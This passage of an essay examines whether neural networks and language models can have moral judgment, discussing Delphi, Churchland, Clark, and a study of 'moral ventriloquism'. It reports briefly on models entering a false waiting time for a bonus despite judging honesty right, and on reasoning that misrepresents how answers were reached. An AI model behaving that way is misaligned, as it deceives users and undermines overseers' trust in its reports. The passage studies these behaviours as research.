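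Activity in the visual cortex therefore carries some information about features that correlate with moral categories, but those features need not be moral. Photographs of harm may contain weapons and photographs of care may contain babies, and both a brain and a network have to represent objects to recognise them. This explanation is more likely because the object classifier did almost as well as MoralNet. Repeating the brain comparison with the original AlexNet would help, because an equally good match would show that the moral training had added nothing. The 120 photographs also came from the collection used to develop MoralNet, so a test with new ones would be more convincing.

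Even a much closer match would not show how people acquired their categories. MoralNet learned from thousands of labels supplied by adults, and the people in the scanner were adults who could already tell cheating from fair play. Nativists, constructivists and Bayesians would all expect adult brains to distinguish such scenes. To choose between their theories, researchers would have to study children while these distinctions form, as they already study networks at checkpoints during training, and record what each child had experienced by then.

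## What might a network that judges cases correctly still lack?

Suppose a network sorted every new case as a thoughtful adult would. Critics could still object that it had learned people's opinions instead of right and wrong, that it couldn't give reasons, that it had no tendency to act on its verdicts, or that it produced moral language without making moral judgments. Different training might remove some of these faults, so we need to ask whether each objection applies to all networks, all those that learn from text, or only particular models.

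### Learning what people call wrong

In 2021, researchers at Ai2 and the University of Washington released Delphi, a language model that gives moral verdicts on everyday situations. They trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments. As Alizadeh and colleagues note, the collection's creators present it as a record of what participants thought, not as a standard for how to behave. But when a model trained on that record answers new questions, people can easily mistake its answers for such a standard. Someone who asks whether they may read a partner's messages and is told "it's wrong" will probably take this as a verdict on the act, not a prediction of what most participants would say.

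A network can match its training verdicts and still be morally wrong, because the verdicts themselves may be wrong. In *Rules, Know-How, and the Future of Moral Cognition* (2000), Churchland points out that the Book of Exodus lets a master beat a slave senseless, provided the slave survives, and demands death for anyone who curses a parent. A network trained on such verdicts could judge new cases exactly as Exodus would and be wrong about slavery every time. Once it matched all its training verdicts, the loss and its gradient would be zero, so further training on them could never correct it.

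Our own mistakes are harder to see, and the way researchers collect labels can hide them. The Norm Bank draws partly on the ETHICS dataset, for which English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain labelled short scenarios. Its creators discarded ambiguous items by requiring, for example, that four of five people agree. This makes the labels a more reliable record of shared opinion, but it also removes questions on which a minority might have been right. Scoring models by their agreement with people has a similar limitation. Alizadeh and colleagues extracted moral labels from pretrained models without human help but measured success this way, so a model with better moral views than the participants would have lost marks wherever it disagreed with them.

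Kenward and Sinclair (2021) described the resulting dilemma shortly before Delphi appeared, in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*. Drawing on psychological research, they argue that machines that encode today's moral consensus could slow moral progress by reinforcing it. They find this especially worrying now because they think prevailing norms are inadequate for dealing with the environmental crisis. But they think encoding more progressive norms could also hold progress back, so developers can't solve the problem just by choosing better values.

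All this assumes that a whole society can be wrong about morality. Most people who condemn ancient slavery assume this too, since they mean that it was wrong even where it was widely accepted. A relativist who thinks that right and wrong depend on what a society accepts would disagree, and would say that a network trained on representative verdicts has learned everything there is to learn.

### Could experience correct the verdicts?

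Churchland believes that societies can make moral mistakes and discover them. On his account, people live by the moral prototypes they learned as children, discover where these cause trouble, and teach slightly different ones to the next generation. He compares this to science, in which theories change as people test them. Legislatures and courts preserve the lessons beyond any one lifetime. He thinks most of the moral progress since the time of Exodus is in such institutions, and that the average North American today probably has a moral character little better than that of the average person then.

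The only error a network trained on fixed verdicts can make is to disagree with them. People also learn from what happens when they act on a verdict, for example when a punishment makes a feud worse. A network that received such feedback could in principle come to reject verdicts its teachers accepted.

Slavery is a hard test for this reply. A slave owner could do very well in a slave-owning society while the slaves suffered. Social experience counts against slavery only if the learner has access to the slaves' experience and treats their suffering as a failure. Researchers could meet the first condition by changing the training data, but the second requires a moral standard that the feedback doesn't supply.

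The comparison with science is weakest here. Churchland notes that sailors using Earth-centred astronomy could navigate to within a few hundred kilometres, while satellite navigation is accurate to within a metre. Nobody disputes that a ship is in the wrong place, but people do dispute whether a social arrangement has failed, often because they disagree about whose interests matter. Campbell and Hunter (2000) similarly observe in *Moral Epistemology Naturalized* that philosophers can reasonably assume that science has produced knowledge and then try to explain how. They add that doubts about moral knowledge are common and serious enough that making the same assumption in ethics can seem to beg the question.

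The philosopher Andy Clark argues in *Word and Action* (2000) that people can flourish in many kinds of society, and that a society's moral language helps create the social world in which its members have to succeed. Experience might therefore improve several different moralities without making them converge. Clark still believes in moral progress, but in *Making Moral Space*, a reply to Churchland, he describes it mainly as growing sensitivity to other people's needs, reasons and desires. Slavery is clearly a failure by that measure, but a network might not learn the measure from feedback about how well it got along in society.

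Text has an advantage over a set of majority verdicts because it includes dissent. A large corpus contains arguments for abolishing slavery as well as laws that allowed it. A test from the Delphi project gives some evidence that models learn to separate how the world is from how it should be. It combines 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups of people, as in "women have the right to equal pay". Alizadeh and colleagues gave all 8,094 combinations to four models. The pretrained versions got about 12% wrong on average and the chat versions about 10%, compared with 4% for labels chosen to be consistent with each other. When the statements said people *should* have the right, all the models made significantly fewer errors. The researchers treat errors on the original wording as social bias, but some could be accurate reports that a group lacks the right in practice.

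The objection is therefore strongest against training on people's verdicts alone, and it would apply equally to a child who learned only from verdicts. It is weaker against training on text, which also includes criticism of those verdicts. It doesn't count against networks in general, because if Churchland is right that brains are networks, some networks have already criticised their own society's morality.

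### Sorting cases and giving reasons

Guarini concedes that his Moral Case Classifier can't offer reasons for its verdicts. Clark would consider this a serious gap. He argued in 1996, and again in *Word and Action*, that moral thought depends on language as well as on the skills that Churchland describes. Churchland had called rules that people can state a "pale and partial reflection" of moral character. Clark replies that this is like calling a rake and a plough pale reflections of a farmer's ability to farm, when these tools let the farmer work land that no one could work with bare hands.

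Language is primarily a tool for solving problems together. When people with different needs have to agree on a law about euthanasia, each side must explain its concerns, listen to the other's, and exchange proposals until they find one both can accept. A private sense of which prototype fits the case isn't enough, because other people can't inspect it. Clark therefore treats moral rules as shared reference points for discussion, even though they express much less than each person knows.

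Words can also make patterns easier to learn. Clark describes an experiment in which chimpanzees learned to associate one plastic token with pairs of matching objects, such as two cups, and another with pairs that didn't match, such as a cup and a shoe. They could then learn to judge whether two pairs showed the same relation. For example, two cups and two shoes do, because the objects in each pair match. Chimpanzees without the token training couldn't learn this. Clark suggests that the trained chimpanzees recalled the token for each pair and checked whether the tokens matched, which was easier than comparing the relations directly. Words such as "promise" and "right" might similarly help a child notice what very different situations have in common.

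Finally, putting a thought into words makes it easier to criticise. Someone can ask whether a plan is cowardly, or how they would feel if everybody acted the same way. Clark thinks people learn this kind of self-criticism partly from public arguments, which they then continue in their heads.

Churchland accepted most of this, and agreed that an account based only on brain mechanisms would leave out something vital. He and Clark still disagree about whether animals have moral cognition. Wolves and chimpanzees share food, form alliances and sometimes drive out a member of the group, and Churchland counts this as moral cognition without language. He thinks most human social life works the same way, with rules and arguments used mainly when something goes wrong. Clark regards the animals' behaviour as socially skilled but not yet moral, because they don't give reasons or question their own aims.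 He compares it to an animal's rough sense of quantity, which isn't mathematics. They disagree partly about how to use the word "moral", since both accept that language greatly extends what a social animal can do.

Clark's argument is a good objection to the Moral Case Classifier, which outputs a single number. It applies much less to language models, which learn moral vocabulary from the start and can state each side's concerns, propose a compromise and revise it after criticism. Reasoning in words can also affect what they do. In Reblitz-Richardson's experiments, a model's actions matched its judgments more closely when it was allowed to reason about the stakes before acting.

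A model can write reasons that it didn't use to reach its verdict. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that models' written reasoning often misrepresents how they reached an answer, even in models built to reason, such as DeepSeek R1. One way to check is to change the stated reason in the case. If a model's stated reason that a doctor should reveal a diagnosis is that the patient asked to know, removing the request should lower the model's confidence in that verdict. People also sometimes invent reasons after making a judgment, so this failure wouldn't fully distinguish models from people.

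Such a network also only partly meets Clark's standard for joint problem-solving. It can help two people reach an agreement, but Clark thinks moral thought includes examining one's own needs and goals. A model that had none could mediate a dispute without being a party to it. It would also inherit the emphases of the language it learned from. Clark gives the example of the legal right to refuse life-prolonging treatment, which people had recently begun to call a "right to die" when he was writing. The new name suggests an argument for assisted suicide that the old description didn't. A model trained on text that uses one label may produce some arguments more easily than others, as people do.

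This objection therefore applies only to networks limited to sorting cases, since Clark accepts Churchland's account of the brain as a network and adds language to it. Training on text supplies part of what he thinks is missing, though particular models may still give reasons that have little to do with their verdicts.

### Judging an act wrong without being moved

Suppose someone agrees that stealing is wrong but feels no reluctance to steal and no guilt afterwards. Philosophers disagree about whether this person really judges stealing to be wrong. Internalists think that a sincere moral judgment brings at least some motivation, so the person must be using "wrong" to mean something like "what other people call wrong". Externalists think the judgment can be sincere and that the person lacks a separate desire to do what is right.

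Internalists accept that other desires can outweigh the motivation, so a tempted person may steal and still feel reluctant. Their best evidence is that when people change their minds about what is right, their motives usually change too. Someone who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong will normally feel some pull towards giving it up. Externalists reply that most people already want to do the right thing, so a new belief about what is right is enough to redirect that desire. They also point to severe depression, which can leave people's moral opinions intact while draining their motivation to act on them. Many internalists respond with a weaker claim, that moral judgments motivate people only insofar as they are rational or psychologically healthy.

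The dispute affects what moral facts could be like. Campbell and Hunter mention the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who argued that properties with a built-in demand for action would be unlike anything else in the world. Externalists can avoid this problem because they don't think recognising a moral fact has to move anyone. The motivation could come from the person, so the fact itself could be ordinary.

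Brain damage can separate knowing from doing, at least in practical matters. Churchland discusses a patient known as EVR, an accountant who had a tumour removed from the front of his brain. His IQ was still 140 after the operation, but within six months he had lost his job through irresponsibility and made a series of damaging financial decisions. The surgery had cut connections between an area involved in complex planning and one involved in fear and anxiety. Churchland argues that EVR could still reason about his options, but lacked the emotional reactions that normally help people reject bad ones. This fits externalism quite well. However, most of EVR's failures were of prudence rather than morality, and an internalist could say his judgments had changed in ways an IQ test wouldn't detect.

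In Campbell and Hunter's collection, the philosopher Michael Stingl suggests how recognition and motivation might have developed together. He argues that sympathy lets a chimpanzee recognise another's suffering as bad and also moves it to respond. If human moral judgment grew out of sympathy, recognition and motivation would normally occur together, even if one could occur without the other. A network trained to predict labels or words has no such history, so there is no reason to expect the same connection in it.

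A classifier is the clearest case of a verdict without motivation, because its output doesn't lead it to act. An internalist would say that it makes no moral judgments, while an externalist could say that it makes them without caring. Language models are harder to interpret because they can also act. One of Ai2's models favoured the honest waiting time when it judged the case from outside, but usually entered a false one when put in Dana's place. An externalist could say that it knew what was right but wasn't sufficiently moved to do it. An internalist could say that it had only predicted what a good judge would say. Or it might have had some tendency towards honesty that the bonus outweighed, which would explain why models acted against their judgments less often without the pressure.

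The comparison between the two models built from the same Llama weights is more informative, because only one of them showed a gap between judgment and action. The link between judgment and action therefore depended on post-training. This resembles the externalist view that something must be added to a judgment before it affects behaviour. But a tendency to act is not obviously a motive, since a thermostat reliably turns on the heating without wanting anyone to be warm.

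A network trained only to predict text may judge cases correctly but lack the motivation to act on its judgments, because describing a theft accurately lowers the loss as effectively as describing an act of honesty. This is a strong objection to pretraining on text alone, but not to networks in general if human brains are networks, since people are often moved by their moral judgments. Reinforcement learning can give a model a tendency to act well, but good behaviour alone wouldn't show whether the model acts because of its moral judgment or from a separately trained habit.

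### Moral language without moral judgment

Kasat and colleagues suspect that language models have learned to sound morally mature without judging maturely. They call this moral ventriloquism. To test for it, they used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that people's moral reasoning develops through six stages. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including one in which a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. The models answered directly, after step-by-step reasoning, or in the role of a moral philosopher. Another language model assigned each of the more than 600 answers to a stage.

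| Stage | Main concern | Models' answers | Typical for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding punishment | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | Self-interest | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | Other people's expectations | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | Following rules | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | Abstract principles, such as rights | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | Universal ethical principles | 31% | 5% |

The models gave answers at the two highest stages 86% of the time, compared with about 20% for people. Every model averaged between stages 5 and 6, including one with only 8 billion parameters. The average barely changed between dilemmas, from 5.28 for one about stolen food to 5.61 for one about a runaway trolley. Kasat and colleagues argue that real moral development would have produced more variation, and that post-training has taught the models a fixed style of moral language.

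They also report what they call moral decoupling, in which some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave justifications at stages 5 and 6 but chose actions that seemed to fit stages 3 and 4. This is their most direct evidence that a model's moral language can fail to match its judgment. But across all the models, stated reasoning and chosen action mostly agreed, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one).

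Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, so it is also unclear how an action could have a stage. People can make the same choice for very different reasons. Heinz might steal the drug because his family expects it (stage 3) or because he thinks life matters more than property (stage 5 or 6). A model that defends the theft by appealing to the right to life hasn't contradicted itself just because other people would steal for simpler reasons.

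The high stages are weak evidence of ventriloquism. Developers train models to give answers that mention rights and avoiding harm, which score high on Kohlberg's scheme. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that this could make their interpretation circular. The three models used as judges agreed closely, with average scores of 5.35 to 5.47, but they had similar post-training and could all overrate impressive language. No human raters checked the scores. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The shares in the table imply an average stage of 5.12, while the averages for the 13 models have a mean of 5.38.

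As a partial control, the researchers compare Qwen3-30B Coder, a model specialised for programming, with general-purpose models. They say it had less moral post-training and scored lower. But its average was 5.33, higher than the 5.00 of Qwen3-32B, the general-purpose model closest to it in size. It did score lower than two much larger Qwen models, but size could explain that difference. The study included no models that were only pretrained, which would have been the natural way to test whether post-training is responsible.

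The study also didn't observe development, because it compared finished models of different sizes, and a small model isn't a younger version of a large one. Comparing checkpoints from a single model's training would be a better test, but a model could still acquire sound moral judgment without going through Kohlberg's stages in order. The similar scores across dilemmas don't show that the models ignored the details, because two answers that appeal to abstract principles can score alike even if they reach opposite conclusions for different reasons.

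Other studies give better evidence for the objection. Reblitz-Richardson compared a model's verdict with its action in the same situation, without having to assign a stage to either. Fitzgerald's classifiers often failed when a few changed words reversed the right answer. Against the objection, probes find directions for different moral concerns, which suggests that some models represent more than a general moral tone. This doesn't show that the models use those directions when they explain a verdict.

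The objection therefore applies to particular models, and to anyone who treats a fluent explanation as proof of moral judgment. It is not a general argument against networks or learning from text. Kasat and colleagues propose a more direct test, using pairs of dilemmas in which the most high-minded answer sometimes recommends the wrong act. For example, a model might have to choose between an eloquent appeal to patients' freedom and a plain warning that the patient is too confused to decide. Varying the patient's condition while keeping both statements the same would show whether the model responds to the facts or the language.
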